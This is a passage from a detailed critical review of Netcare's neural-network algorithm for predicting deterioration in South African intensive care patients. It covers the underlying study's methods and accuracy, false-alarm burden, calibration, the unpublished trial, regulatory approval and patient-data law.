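Thiele and colleagues also leave out the number of hidden units. The settings they do report (the logistic function, squared error, the type of backpropagation, the stopping threshold of 0.01) are all neuralnet's defaults, as listed by Günther and Fritsch. The default for the hidden layer is a single unit. If they kept that default too, their network has only seven weights and constants, and it ranks patients by a weighted sum of four vital signs, much as an older statistical method would. With ten hidden units, it would have 61 weights and constants, fitted to 42 patients who deteriorated, and it might have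 memorised those patients' quirks. The published description is compatible with either, and without the weights nobody outside the project can rebuild the network to check.

### The four rivals

Thiele and colleagues gave the same four inputs to four other models.

- Logistic regression multiplies each vital sign by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through the logistic function, which makes it a neural network with no hidden layer.
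- Linear discriminant analysis treats deteriorating and stable patients as two clouds of points with the same shape and draws a flat boundary between them.
- A random forest combines 500 decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the patients and choosing between two randomly picked vital signs at every branch.
- A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, and the version used here lets that boundary curve.

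The neural network performed best, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.76 to 0.78 for the other models. It may have been close to a logistic regression, so the type of model probably matters less than Netcare's phrase "underpinned by complex mathematics" suggests.

Thiele and colleagues didn't compare the algorithm with simpler predictors, such as the National Early Warning Score, the patient's current qSOFA, or a crude rule like "breathing rate above 20". If one of those came close to 0.81, a hospital would have little reason to license a neural network.

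Each of the five models probably received only four numbers per patient, one smoothed value for each vital sign, with no earlier readings for comparison. The support vector machine's settings suggest this, because its gamma is 1/4 and the software's default gamma is 1 divided by the number of inputs. If so, a patient whose breathing rate has climbed from 16 to 22 since breakfast would get the same output as one who has been at 22 all along, other things being equal, though a doctor would usually worry more about the first. Continuous monitoring would then give the model fresher and cleaner numbers but no information about the trend.

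### Where the ten hours came from

For each patient who deteriorated, Thiele and colleagues had readings from the 24 hours before the event. They varied how long before the event the two-hour window fell and measured how well the vital signs in it separated the two groups. The window ten hours before deterioration gave the best AUCs, and they used it to compare the models.

It is odd that the best result came at this horizon, because patients generally look more ill as a crisis approaches, which should make prediction easier. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, trained sepsis models on American intensive care records and applied them to 40,132 stays at the Charité. With a few exceptions, the predictions were more accurate closer to the onset of sepsis. On the American data, the AUC was highest, at 0.92,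 one hour before sepsis began.

There may be a medical explanation. Staff who see a patient struggling will give oxygen, fluids or drugs, and these can push the vital signs back towards normal for some hours before the treatment fails. But chance could also explain the result. A two-hour window has 23 hourly positions in a day, and an AUC calculated on 73 patients is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so the best of many positions will probably owe some of its score to luck. The AUCs at the other positions would show whether performance rises gradually towards ten hours or jumps only there, but Thiele and colleagues don't report them.

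They also describe ten hours as the goal of the study, and TCC's partner was already advertising a ten-hour warning for TCC's German algorithm in April 2023. So ten hours may have been the target before the study reported it as a result.

It isn't clear which patients Thiele and colleagues used to choose the horizon and the four vital signs. If they used only the 100 training patients, the test remains fair. If they used all 173, or the 73 test patients, some of the test's answers had already shaped the model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the current guidance on reporting such studies, define test data as data that researchers have not used for training, tuning or choosing a model. By that definition the study falls short in at least one respect, because Thiele and colleagues picked the neural network as the best of five on the same 73 patients whose results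 they then reported for it. With five fairly similar models this probably inflates the AUC only a little. (They followed the 2015 edition of the guidance, which Collins and colleagues had replaced six months before the paper was submitted.)

The model was trained to tell stable patients apart from those ten hours from deterioration. The bedside monitor updates every 15 minutes, so it will also assess patients who are two or twenty hours away, and the study has no results for them. Do and colleagues argue for testing such models at every hour of a patient's stay, because that is how hospitals use them.

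### Which hours of a stable patient's stay?

"Ten hours before deterioration" has no meaning for the 97 patients who never deteriorated, so researchers have to choose a period from those patients' stays for the comparison. Thiele and colleagues don't say which period they chose.

If the data for each stable patient came from their last day in intensive care, when they were about to leave because they were better, it would be easy to tell them apart from patients heading for a crisis. But a nurse needs to know which of two patients who both look poorly on their third day will get worse. Comparing patients at a similar point in their stays is a much harder test and closer to what the nurse has to judge.

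The effect can be large. Moor and colleagues describe a research group whose results dropped drastically once it matched the timing of stable patients to that of sepsis patients. When Do and colleagues matched the timing in their American data, the AUC at a fixed horizon of six hours fell by 0.14. The same fall would lower the network's AUC from 0.81 to 0.67. But matching made hardly any difference on the Charité data, so its effect on the Netcare result is uncertain.

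Thiele and colleagues gave no details on this point, and neither did 16 of the 22 studies that Moor and colleagues reviewed. One sentence would settle it, and this is perhaps the omission in Thiele and colleagues' paper most worth asking Netcare about.

### Forecasting a score from its own ingredients

Breathing rate and systolic pressure are both inputs to the model and parts of the score it predicts. Reviewers check for this kind of overlap when they use PROBAST, a standard checklist for bias in prediction studies. *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, a review of cancer models, found that about three quarters of the models kept their predictors out of the definition of the outcome.

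Moor and colleagues call the problem circularity. In the worst case, a model only repeats the rule that defines the outcome. The ten-hour gap prevents the crudest form of this in the Netcare model, which has no access to later breathing rates. But vital signs tend to persist from hour to hour. A patient who takes 21 breaths a minute now is more likely to take 22 this evening than a patient who now takes 14, and a model can achieve a good AUC from that pattern alone.

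The share of the result that comes from persistence depends partly on patients' starting scores. Patients had to have a qSOFA below 2 to be included, so they could start at 0 or 1. A patient already breathing 24 times a minute has one point, so a drop in blood pressure or some confusion would be enough to count as deterioration. Thiele and colleagues don't report how many patients started with a point or which parts of the score later changed.

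A hospital that wants to prevent collapse still has good reason to forecast fast breathing and low blood pressure, even if the forecast is partly obvious. Staff can also apply qSOFA to every patient without having to agree on a diagnosis. An outcome such as death or an emergency call would have avoided the overlap, but deaths are rarer, and a sample of 173 patients would have included few.

The third part of the score, the coma scale, creates a separate timing problem because it enters the record only when someone writes it down. Thiele and colleagues describe the prediction as coming ten hours before "documentation in clinical records". If a patient grows confused at noon and the next coma score is recorded at 18:00, the study may date the deterioration to 18:00. Six of the ten hours of warning would then be a delay in paperwork. A sedated patient could also be counted as deteriorating without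 having got worse. The paper has no breakdown showing how often either happened.

### The authors' own reservations

Thiele and colleagues call the model's accuracy "satisfactory" and the risk of bias from routine data "very high". Hospital staff recorded the data for patient care, not research, and some notes on diagnoses and treatments were too poor to use. Limiting each patient to 24 hours left out information such as length of stay. The study tested whether the model could predict a score, but not whether patients do better when doctors receive the prediction.

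They want the model tested on an external dataset, and a separate test of whether it predicts sepsis. External tests are rare in this field, and only 3 of the 22 studies in Moor and colleagues' review included external data. Performance can fall when a model is used elsewhere. The main model that Do and colleagues trained on American patients had an AUC of 0.84 on American data and 0.67 in Berlin. This is less of a risk for Netcare, which plans to use its model where the data came from. Netcare more urgently needs a test on the kind of patient the study left out, because a live system covers everyone in the unit, not only the 2.4% with perfect records.

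Thiele and colleagues published a research model, which may or may not be the product Netcare wants to distribute. In May 2025 Netcare cited the paper as the research behind the tool then going live, but in August 2026 it gave no version number for the submitted algorithm and did not mention retraining. Retraining would have been sensible, since by 2025 Netcare had connected equipment in all its intensive care units and should have had complete records for far more than 173 patients. But a retrained network has new weights, may need a new cut-off, and could perform better or worse than the one in the paper.

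## What the published accuracy means at the bedside

The only published accuracy figures are for the research model, whichever version of the software Netcare has submitted. Thiele and colleagues tested it and the four alternatives on the 73 patients held back from training, of whom 34 deteriorated and 39 stayed stable.

### Results on 73 patients

The counts of patients in this table follow from the published percentages.

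| Model | AUC (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged, of 34 who deteriorated | Flagged, of 39 who did not | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.81 (0.72 to 0.91) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 29 | 13 | 69% |
| Random forest | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.89) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 24 | 8 | 75% |
| Support vector machine | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.89) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.77 (0.65 to 0.88) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 25 | 10 | 71% |
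| Logistic regression | 0.76 (0.65 to 0.88) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 25 | 10 | 71% |

The network performed slightly better than the random forest. Pairing each of the 34 deteriorating patients with each of the 39 stable ones gives 1,326 pairs. The network gave the deteriorating patient the higher score in about 1,079 of them, and the random forest did so in about 1,036. The intervals overlap so widely that the random forest could easily have done better in a different sample of 73 patients.

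Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, especially when both scored the same patients, so a direct test of the difference would have helped. Thiele and colleagues report a p-value beside each AUC, from 0.002 to 0.011, without explaining what it tests. It can't be a comparison of the network with the other models, because the network has a p-value too.

The network caught five more deteriorating patients than the random forest and raised five more false alarms. Part of that difference comes from the cut-offs, which were 0.335 for the network and 0.435 for the forest. A lower cut-off would have made the forest more sensitive too.

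Thiele and colleagues give no intervals for sensitivity and specificity. Applying Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions in small samples, to the counts above gives approximate 95% intervals of 0.70 to 0.94 for sensitivity and 0.51 to 0.79 for specificity. On similar patients, the network might therefore miss between 6% and 30% of those who deteriorate and raise false alarms for between about a fifth and a half of those who remain stable. These ranges account only for chance variation in sampling, not for the doubts about how the study chose its patients and which hours of their stays it used.

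Splitting the patients at random made the uncertainty worse. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) advise against random splitting because in a small dataset it leaves too few patients to build a reliable model and too few to test it precisely. They recommend methods such as bootstrapping, in which researchers build the model on all the patients, then rebuild it on many random resamples to estimate how much testing on the same patients exaggerates its accuracy. Frank Harrell, whose guidelines Thiele and colleagues cite to support their sample size, is a co-author of the paper.

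### When deterioration is rarer

In the test set, 47% of patients deteriorated and 69% of the network's alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms depends heavily on the share of patients who deteriorate. If the network monitored 1,000 patients, of whom 50 (5%) would deteriorate in the next ten hours, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag about 43 (85%) of those 50 patients. It would also flag about 317 (a third) of the 950 stable patients. About 12% of the roughly 360 alarms would be correct.

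| Share who deteriorate | True alarms per 1,000 patients | Missed patients | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (test set) | 397 | 69 | 178 | 69% |
| 10% | 85 | 15 | 300 | 22% |
| 5% | 43 | 7 | 317 | 12% |

A hospital can do the same calculation for any rate of deterioration using the network's positive likelihood ratio, which Thiele and colleagues put at 2.56. An alarm multiplies the odds of deterioration by that number. At a rate of 5%, the odds are 1 to 19 before the alarm and 2.56 to 19 after it, which is again a probability of 12%.

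The negative predictive value, by contrast, rises as deterioration becomes rarer. In the test set, 84% of the patients without an alarm stayed stable. If 5% of patients deteriorated, that figure would be 99%, a small improvement on the 95% of all patients who would stay stable.

We do not know which row of the table fits Netcare's units. The relevant rate is the share of patients who deteriorate within the next ten hours, not at any time in their stay, so the 5% row may be realistic even for intensive care. If 40% of patients deteriorate at some point in a stay of about 100 hours, only about 4% of the ten-hour periods contain a deterioration. The rate could be higher in units where many patients are on sedatives, because a qSOFA of 2 may be common there.

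The comparison with the random forest also changes when deterioration is rare. In the test set, the network raised one more false alarm for each extra patient it caught. If 5% of 1,000 patients deteriorated, the forest would catch 35 of them and raise 195 false alarms. The network would catch about seven more and raise about 122 more false alarms, or roughly 17 for each extra patient caught. Some hospitals would accept that trade-off and others wouldn't, but the decision is much harder than it appears from the test set.

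When deterioration is rare, a useful alarm needs a very high specificity. Hu, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Adult Patients with Hematologic Malignancies*, built a neural network for a blood cancer ward in Los Angeles. Its sensitivity was 84%, about the same as that of the Netcare model, but its specificity was 98%. They calculated that 89% of its alarms would be right among patients receiving donor stem cells, 16% of whom deteriorated, and 32% among patients receiving their own stem cells, of whom only 1% did. With the Netcare model's sensitivity and specificity, the same two groups would give about 32% and 3%. (Hu and colleagues had only 43 deteriorations to work with, so their figures may be flattering.)

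### Scoring every 15 minutes

This section has so far treated each patient as having a single score. Soteria, which presumably runs the model at Netcare, scores each patient 96 times a day, and any of those scores can cross the cut-off even when the patient is stable.

If a third of stable patients are above the cut-off at any one moment, the share who have set off at least one false alarm could rise well above a third over several days. It would reach 70% after three scores if each score were independent of the last. Real scores are far from independent, because vital signs persist and the two-hour median filter makes consecutive scores even more alike, so the share rises more slowly. Do and colleagues describe the same effect in their sepsis models, where longer stays tended to produce higher peak scores by chance.

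They also counted the alarms for patients who never developed sepsis, with the model scoring every patient hourly and set to catch 80% of the hours leading up to sepsis. The last two columns apply these alarm rates to a hypothetical ten-bed unit full of such patients.

| Data | Alarms per patient per hour | With a four-hour silence after each alarm | Alarms per day, ten beds | Alarms per day with silencing |
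|---|---|---|---|---|
| American hospital | 0.25 | 0.06 | 60 | 14 |
| Charité, Berlin | 0.55 | 0.14 | 132 | 34 |

In Berlin, patients who developed sepsis set off 0.74 alarms an hour, only about a third more than patients who didn't. The American figures are probably the better guide to Netcare, since the model's AUC there was 0.84, close to the network's 0.81. But they are still very rough, because Do and colleagues predicted a different outcome from different inputs. Neither Netcare nor TCC has published the number of alarms per bed per day, which is perhaps the figure a nursing manager would most want.

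Frequent scoring can also catch patients the network missed earlier. A patient missed ten hours before deterioration may cross the cut-off six hours later, which still leaves a useful four hours of warning. The published sensitivity does not count these later detections.

Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more deteriorating patients. How many more depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores for deteriorating and stable patients follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81 implies that a cut-off high enough to flag only half of the deteriorating patients would still flag about 10% of the stable ones. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 5% deteriorate, this would produce 25 true alarms and about 98 false ones. False alarms would fall by more than two thirds and one alarm in five would be correct, but the number of missed patients would rise from 7 to 25.

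Soteria changes colour at 40% and 75%, so it in effect has more than one cut-off. If its percentage is the network's output, staff who react only to red would get fewer false alarms than the published specificity implies and miss more patients than the published sensitivity implies. Nobody has published the sensitivity or specificity of either colour change.

### What a displayed risk of 75% means

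Nurses may take a percentage on a screen literally, so it matters whether the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match what happens. If it is, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% deteriorate. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it predicts twice the actual risk for everybody.

Researchers often check calibration by fitting a line to the log-odds of the risk:

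ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b · ln( q / (1 − q) )

Here q is the predicted risk, p is the risk observed among patients with that prediction, a is the intercept and b is the slope. Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Collins and colleagues explain that a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, while a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

Thiele and colleagues report an intercept of −0.12 and a slope of 1.26 for the network. If they used the usual formula, a predicted risk of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of about 13%, 50% to about 47%, and 75% to about 78%. So the network slightly overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones, which is a mild fault.

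Overfitting, in which a network memorises its training patients, typically pushes the slope below 1. Three of the rival models had slopes between 0.80 and 0.88. The network's slope of 1.26 is therefore a little reassuring, although with only 73 test patients the true value could well be 1 or lower.

A bigger problem arises when the rate of deterioration differs from that in the training data. The network was trained on 100 patients, of whom 42 deteriorated, so its predictions reflect a high rate of deterioration. On a unit where 5% of patients deteriorate in the next ten hours, the starting odds are about 14 times lower. A displayed risk of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, would then correspond to an actual risk of about 18%. The red 75% would overstate the urgency, though the doctor should probably still take a look, because 18% is more than three times the average patient's risk.

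This calculation assumes that Soteria shows the network's raw output and that only the rate of deterioration differs. Netcare can correct the percentages without changing how the model ranks patients, and it may already have done so.

A slope and an intercept can also miss errors in part of the risk range. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, therefore ask researchers to plot observed against predicted risk over the whole range. In their example, a model of death after a heart attack predicted the total number of deaths to within about 1% but overestimated the risk for patients whose predicted risk was above 20%. Thiele and colleagues did not publish such a plot.

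### Alarms that nobody answers

False alarms take up time and lead staff to ignore later alarms. This loss of sensitivity, called alarm fatigue, can make staff respond late or not at all. Intensive care units already have many alarms. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint et al., 2025) reports about 13.5 million from 7,163 patients in the Charité's intensive care units between August 2019 and June 2021, or nearly 1,900 per patient, even though some units' logs were incomplete. According to earlier studies cited in the paper, fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms call for any treatment.

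*Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) measured how staff at a hospital in Ashdod, Israel, responded to alarms from bedside monitors. Pairs of nursing students watched for half an hour at a time and noted whether anyone reacted to an alarm, counting even a glance at the screen. In the adult intensive care unit, staff reacted to 64% of 117 alarms in 2022. The hospital then trained the nurses and let them set the alarm limits, which had previously been left to doctors. In March 2024, staff reacted to 45% of 78 alarms.

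The paper's abstract gives an unchanged 50% for the adult unit, which contradicts the results table. Whichever is right, at least a third of the alarms got no visible reaction, even after the researchers excluded alarms they judged irrelevant. In some cases, nurses who knew their patients may have rightly judged that no reaction was needed. But in the second survey, 3 of the 14 adult-unit staff who replied agreed that they sometimes don't hear an alarm at all.

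The comparison with Netcare is limited because Soteria shows a coloured percentage and a banner in the patient's record. These are probably less tiring than a beeping monitor, and also easier to overlook.

Even a correct ten-hour warning can feel like a false alarm. Klopfenstein and colleagues count an alarm as actionable only if staff respond with a treatment to counteract deterioration, such as more oxygen or a different drug dose, so examining the patient doesn't count. A doctor who gets a correct warning at 08:00 may find nothing to treat yet, and after several such visits may respond more slowly to later alarms.

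### The case for a sensitive tool

Thiele and colleagues prefer the network because it misses few patients. They call it "a powerful screening tool" for finding high-risk patients very early, and accept that it "might tend towards false positives". That is reasonable if checking a patient takes little effort and missing one is dangerous. In intensive care, a nurse is usually close by and can check a patient in a minute or two. A false alarm is a bigger problem if it leads to blood tests or a course of antibiotics that the patient didn't need.

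The paper's discussion section correctly states that the other four models produce fewer false positives than the artificial neural network (ANN), but the next sentence contradicts this by arguing that "lower rates of false positives suggest possible greater utility for the ANN model". The network had the most false positives of the five, 13 against 8 to 10. "False positives" is probably a slip for "false negatives", since the network missed 5 deteriorating patients and the others missed 9 or 10. The error doesn't affect the results, but a reader who skips the table could think that the network raises the fewest false alarms.

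Researchers can measure the trade-off with a single number called net benefit, which adds credit for each true alarm and subtracts a penalty for each false one. The penalty depends on how many false alarms a hospital would tolerate to catch one more patient. Do and colleagues found a modest net benefit for their sepsis model on American data and a limited one in Berlin. Thiele and colleagues didn't calculate net benefit, but at a 5% rate, their network's alarms would be worth having only if a hospital would accept at least seven or eight false alarms for each true one.

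### Has anyone tested the model on other patients?

The 73 test patients came from the same database as the 100 training patients, so the study is an internal validation. This is still much better than testing a model only on the patients used to build it, which can be misleading. Collins and colleagues show this with a model of death after injury whose true AUC was about 0.82. When they built it on samples of 200 patients and tested it on those same patients, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to nearly 1.

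External validation means testing a finished model, without refitting it, on relevant data not used to develop it. Riley and colleagues explain that it can check whether the result is reproducible in similar patients and a similar setting, or whether the model is transportable to a different setting. For Netcare, checking reproducibility would mean testing the model on other intensive care patients in its own hospitals. Checking transportability would matter if "wider use" came to include general wards.

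No external validation of this model appears to have been published by early December 2026. Netcare's May 2025 announcement lists the paper by Thiele and colleagues as its only source on the algorithm. In August 2026 Netcare said that researchers had "meticulously tested" the algorithm over several years, but it gave no results. *MultiCardioNet* (Jandoubi and Akhloufi, 2026) reviews earlier work on deterioration in intensive care and repeats the original AUC, sensitivity and specificity for this model.

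Such tests are feasible. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* includes an external validation of another intensive care alert and compares its alarm burden with that of NEWS2 and SOFA.

Netcare has the monitor data to test its own model, but the outcome depends on the coma scale, so a new test would need nurses to record it on a fixed schedule, at least in some units.

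The other obstacle is that doctors have been able to see the predictions since May 2025. If a doctor responds to an alarm by giving fluids and the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall, the data will show an alarm with no deterioration after it, exactly as they would for a false alarm. Records from before the launch would avoid this problem if Netcare left out the pilot units and the 173 patients already used.

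## Use in Netcare's intensive care units, May 2025 to August 2026

### The pilot and the launch

Before the launch, doctors piloted the algorithm in some of Netcare's intensive care units. Netcare reported the results in one sentence of its May 2025 announcement, saying that the algorithm identified patients at increased risk even when their vital signs were not abnormal enough to cause concern, and that this prompted doctors to consider the new information. Netcare didn't name the units or say how long the pilot lasted or how many patients it included.

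It also didn't say what happened to the patients the algorithm flagged. Any alarm designed to go off early will flag some patients who look fine, and the published network flagged a third of the stable patients in its test. A more useful pilot result would compare how often flagged and unflagged patients with unremarkable vital signs later deteriorated. If 20% of the flagged patients deteriorated and 5% of the others did, the algorithm would be finding risk that staff could easily miss. If the figures were 6% and 5%, its alerts would mostly waste their time.

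The algorithm went live in all Netcare intensive care units on 28 May 2025. The announcement, dated the day before, says the tool "is transforming patient care locally". This claim was premature because the software had run only in the pilot units by then.

Netcare promised doctors a warning eight to ten hours before deterioration is "otherwise clinically identifiable". The 2025 paper supports a weaker claim, because it counts its ten hours back from when the deterioration was recorded, not from when the first signs were visible. The August 2026 release doesn't give a number of hours.

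Friedland based his case for the tool on sepsis. Once a patient shows symptoms, he said, the risk of death is as high as 20%, so doctors who start treatment hours earlier have a better chance of preventing it. That 20% is an upper limit on the share of these patients the tool could save, and probably a very generous one, because it includes patients whose doctors already treat them promptly and patients whom no treatment would save. The tool can help only the remaining patients, and only if the doctor works out from its unexplained percentage that the problem is an infection.

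### What a doctor is expected to do

The doctor probably sees a coloured percentage in CareOn, as shown on DigitalOn Tech's pages. There is little documentation of what the doctor should do in response. Netcare says doctors can "assess and adjust medication" to stop the patient getting worse, and Rodseth speaks of starting therapy much earlier. Thiele and colleagues are more cautious, suggesting that the model could flag patients "for closer monitoring and further investigation".

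Suppose the invented patient from earlier, the 67-year-old man two days after bowel surgery, has a predicted risk of 60% at 08:00, while his qSOFA score is still 0. A doctor who follows Thiele and colleagues might examine his abdomen, send blood to the laboratory and ask the nurse to check on him every half hour. A doctor who wants to use all ten hours of warning might start antibiotics immediately. If the join in his bowel is leaking, early antibiotics could help him a great deal. If he is breathing fast because his wound hurts, he needs pain relief, and antibiotics would expose him to side effects without helping him. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases, so investigating first seems the better default, even though it uses up some of the warning time.

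Neither Netcare nor TCC has published a protocol specifying who must respond to a rising percentage, how quickly, or whether they must record what they did. We don't know, for example, whether a nurse must phone the doctor when the number turns red at night.

A protocol would also be harder to enforce at Netcare than in many public hospitals, because most doctors in South African private hospitals run their own practices and are not hospital employees. Netcare can display the number and train its nurses, but it has less control over how visiting specialists respond. It also has to compete for those specialists, and Medical Brief reports that Netcare hopes to use its data to attract them.

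The missing protocol makes any study harder to interpret. If deaths didn't fall, the alarms might have been wrong, or doctors might have ignored correct ones. Netcare could tell which only if staff logged their responses to the alarms.

### What is known about the study

Netcare said in May 2025 that the launch in all its intensive care units was part of a clinical study of the tool's impact, and that the study had ethics approval. In August 2026, Netcare called the study successful. In neither announcement did it name the ethics committee or the lead researcher, or give the number of patients, the comparison group, the outcome measured or the date the study ended. Netcare described the setting as intensive care units in the first announcement and as intensive care and high care units in the second.

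Researchers normally record such details in a public registry before they start, so that they can't later pick whichever outcome looks best. The August release uses "clinical study" and "clinical trial" interchangeably, but the difference matters because South Africa requires researchers to register clinical trials. Web searches found no entry for the study in the South African or Pan African registries. This is weak evidence that the study is unregistered, since search engines cover registries poorly and the entry might not mention Netcare in its title.

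No results appear to be public either. Netcare cited Thiele and colleagues in May 2025 and would probably have cited a paper reporting results if one had existed by August 2026, but its release that month has no references. Figures could also appear in Netcare's results for the year to September 2026 or in its next annual report.

The study could easily have been large enough to give a clear answer. Netcare has about 1,000 intensive care beds. If two thirds of them are full at any time and the average stay is five days, Netcare has about 49,000 intensive care stays a year. If 15% of patients die, researchers would need roughly 19,500 patients with the tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 14%. Netcare would have treated 19,500 patients in under five months.

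Finding a fair comparison group is harder. Apart from the pilot units, which started earlier, every unit got the tool on the same day, so none was left without it. Netcare could have hidden the percentage for a random half of patients, but this would be hard to reconcile with its statement that doctors in its units now have the tool. It could also have introduced the tool to units in random order over several months and compared the early units with those still waiting. Hospital groups often use this design when they intend to give every unit the tool eventually, but the single launch date rules it out for all but the pilot units.

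The remaining design, a comparison of patients before and after the launch, is the most likely and the easiest to get wrong, because other things also changed at Netcare in this period. Medical Brief reports that a shift in the mix of patients helped to fill intensive care and high care beds in the half-year to March 2026. If the extra patients were less ill than the usual ones, the death rate would fall even if the algorithm had no effect. Suppose 15 of a unit's 100 patients used to die, and the unit now also admits 20 milder cases, of whom one dies. With no change in anyone's care, the death rate drops from 15% to 13.3%, a bigger improvement than the one in the calculation above.

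According to the same report, the average acute stay in Netcare's hospitals fell from 4.43 to 4.39 days, or by about an hour. Most of those patients were probably never in intensive care, so the fall is not evidence that the algorithm shortened stays.

Researchers can reduce the problem by adjusting for age, diagnosis and severity of illness, and by comparing the same months of each year so that the winter flu season doesn't distort the result. It is not known whether Netcare's researchers did this.

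### What "successful" could mean

The two announcements may describe tests of different things. A study of impact would test whether patients do better when their doctors have the tool. But ITWeb writes that the trial evaluated the algorithm's ability to predict serious complications before they become clinically apparent, which is a test of accuracy. That wording is not in Netcare's release, so it may be a journalist's paraphrase, or Netcare may have told ITWeb more than it put in writing.

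If the study tested accuracy, "successful" could mean that the algorithm performed about as well on ordinary intensive care patients as on the 73 in the paper. That would improve on the published evidence by covering patients with incomplete records, whom the paper left out, but it would not show whether anybody benefited.

"Successful" could also mean that the software ran reliably in all the units and that doctors found it useful. Hospitals need to know this before they buy, and many promising tools fail at this stage.

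The strongest meaning would be that fewer patients died, or that they spent less time on ventilators or in intensive care. Netcare's wording gives little support for this. In the August release, Laubscher says that the technology's indicators often create "opportunities to prevent clinical deterioration", and Storm looks forward to better outcomes for patients, but neither says that outcomes have improved. If Netcare had found a fall in deaths, it would probably have said so in the first paragraph, although it might have held the figure back for a journal, since some journals discourage authors from releasing results early.

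### Two statements about SAHPRA

Netcare's two announcements are hard to reconcile on the regulator's role.

| | May 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAHPRA | Netcare has built the algorithm into CareOn "with approval" from SAHPRA | Netcare is applying to SAHPRA to become the distributor |
| Study | Under way in all intensive care units | "Successful" in intensive care and high care units |
| Warning time | Eight to ten hours | No figure |
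| Patient data | No personal data leaves Netcare's systems | Security is "fundamental" to the partnership |

Most likely, SAHPRA first allowed Netcare to use the software in a study, and Netcare now wants permission to distribute it for routine use. This is consistent with Netcare's statement that evidence from the trial supports the new application.

Netcare's wording in May 2025 fits less well with the idea that SAHPRA authorised the study. Netcare mentions SAHPRA's approval in a passage about building the algorithm into CareOn. Four paragraphs later it introduces the study and describes it only as "ethics approved". An ethics committee checks that a study treats its participants properly, and its approval is separate from the regulator's. If SAHPRA had authorised the study, the description of the study would have been the natural place to mention it.

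The earlier approval may instead have belonged to a different company or product. The software in CareOn seems to be Soteria, which DigitalOn Tech's website attributes to CareExcel, while the new application concerns a product made by TCC. "Approval" may also have referred loosely to an informal exchange, such as an official's reply that Netcare needed no licence at that stage. Or SAHPRA may have become stricter after issuing its guidance on medical AI in September 2025, four months after the launch.

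Neither announcement settles the matter, and no SAHPRA document naming the algorithm appears to be public. A licence number or an approval letter from before 28 May 2025 would settle it, and Netcare presumably has one if the approval was formal.

The date of the application is also uncertain. Netcare wrote on 7 August that the algorithm "is being submitted", but ITWeb had reported a day earlier that the company had submitted its application. After the half-year to March 2026, Medical Brief reported that Netcare had "also applied" for three models besides the sepsis one, but did not say to whom. The "also" suggests that Netcare had applied for the sepsis model by then, though it may just be the summariser's wording.

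If the earlier approval covered only a study, it normally wouldn't allow Netcare to keep using the algorithm after the study ended. Netcare describes the study as a success, which suggests that it is over, but doesn't say whether doctors still have the tool while SAHPRA considers the application. They may have it under an extension of the study, or Netcare may have switched it off. Friedland told investors that the group was already using the algorithm, which makes it sound like an everyday tool rather than an experiment.

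### Patient data

In May 2025, Netcare said that the system always protects patients' privacy and that "no personal data ever leaves" its safeguarded IT environment. Presumably, the algorithm runs on computers that Netcare controls, and TCC doesn't receive identifiable bedside readings. This would differ from TCC's German pilot, in which hospitals sent vital signs to Telekom's cloud, according to T-Systems.

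Staff from the Charité and TCC helped to analyse an anonymised copy of Netcare's patient records for the 2025 paper. This doesn't conflict with the promise if nobody can trace the data back to a patient, because it is then no longer personal data. Removing the names may not be enough. Someone who knew that a neighbour entered a particular hospital on a particular night could perhaps find the matching record from the admission time and age. Thiele and colleagues don't describe how Netcare anonymised the data.

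South Africa's data protection law, the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), has been fully enforceable since July 2021. It treats health information as a special category that organisations may not process unless an exception applies. One exception covers hospitals and doctors who need the information to treat a patient and are bound to keep it confidential. Calculating a patient's risk from their vital signs so that their doctor can act on it fits well within this exception.

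Using the same readings to study or improve the algorithm is a separate purpose. POPIA allows research without consent if it serves the public interest and needs the data, or if asking everyone would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In either case, the researchers must protect patients' privacy. A study in all intensive care units, where many patients are sedated, could probably meet that test. But POPIA covers only the data. The National Health Act generally requires written consent for research on living people, although ethics committees can allow exceptions, for example by letting researchers ask patients for consent after they recover. Netcare hasn't said whether it asked patients or their families.

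POPIA allows personal data to be sent abroad when the recipient is subject to rules that give similar protection. European data protection law probably qualifies, so POPIA would not necessarily prevent Netcare from sending data to TCC in Germany. Netcare's promise to keep all personal data in its own systems therefore goes further than the law requires. Netcare did not repeat that promise in August 2026, when Storm said only that data security was fundamental to the partnership. The arrangement may be unchanged, but if the product Netcare wants to distribute runs in TCC's cloud, as the German pilot did, Netcare could not keep its promise.

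POPIA also restricts fully automated decisions that substantially affect a person and are based on a profile of, for example, their health. This rule does not apply to the deterioration algorithm as long as a doctor decides on the treatment, but it would apply to a system that used the percentage to decide automatically who gets the last intensive care bed.

Rodseth wants future models to predict kidney failure and serious breathing trouble even after patients go home, which would mean collecting data outside the hospital. Medical Brief reports that Netcare is also developing a model to identify patients at high risk of readmission, partly to keep costs down for medical schemes, South Africa's non-profit health insurers. Friedland expects the schemes to welcome predictive models. Netcare hasn't said it would give schemes individual patients' predictions. To do so, it would need a separate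 legal basis, because the exception for treatment wouldn't cover an insurer's interest in its costs.

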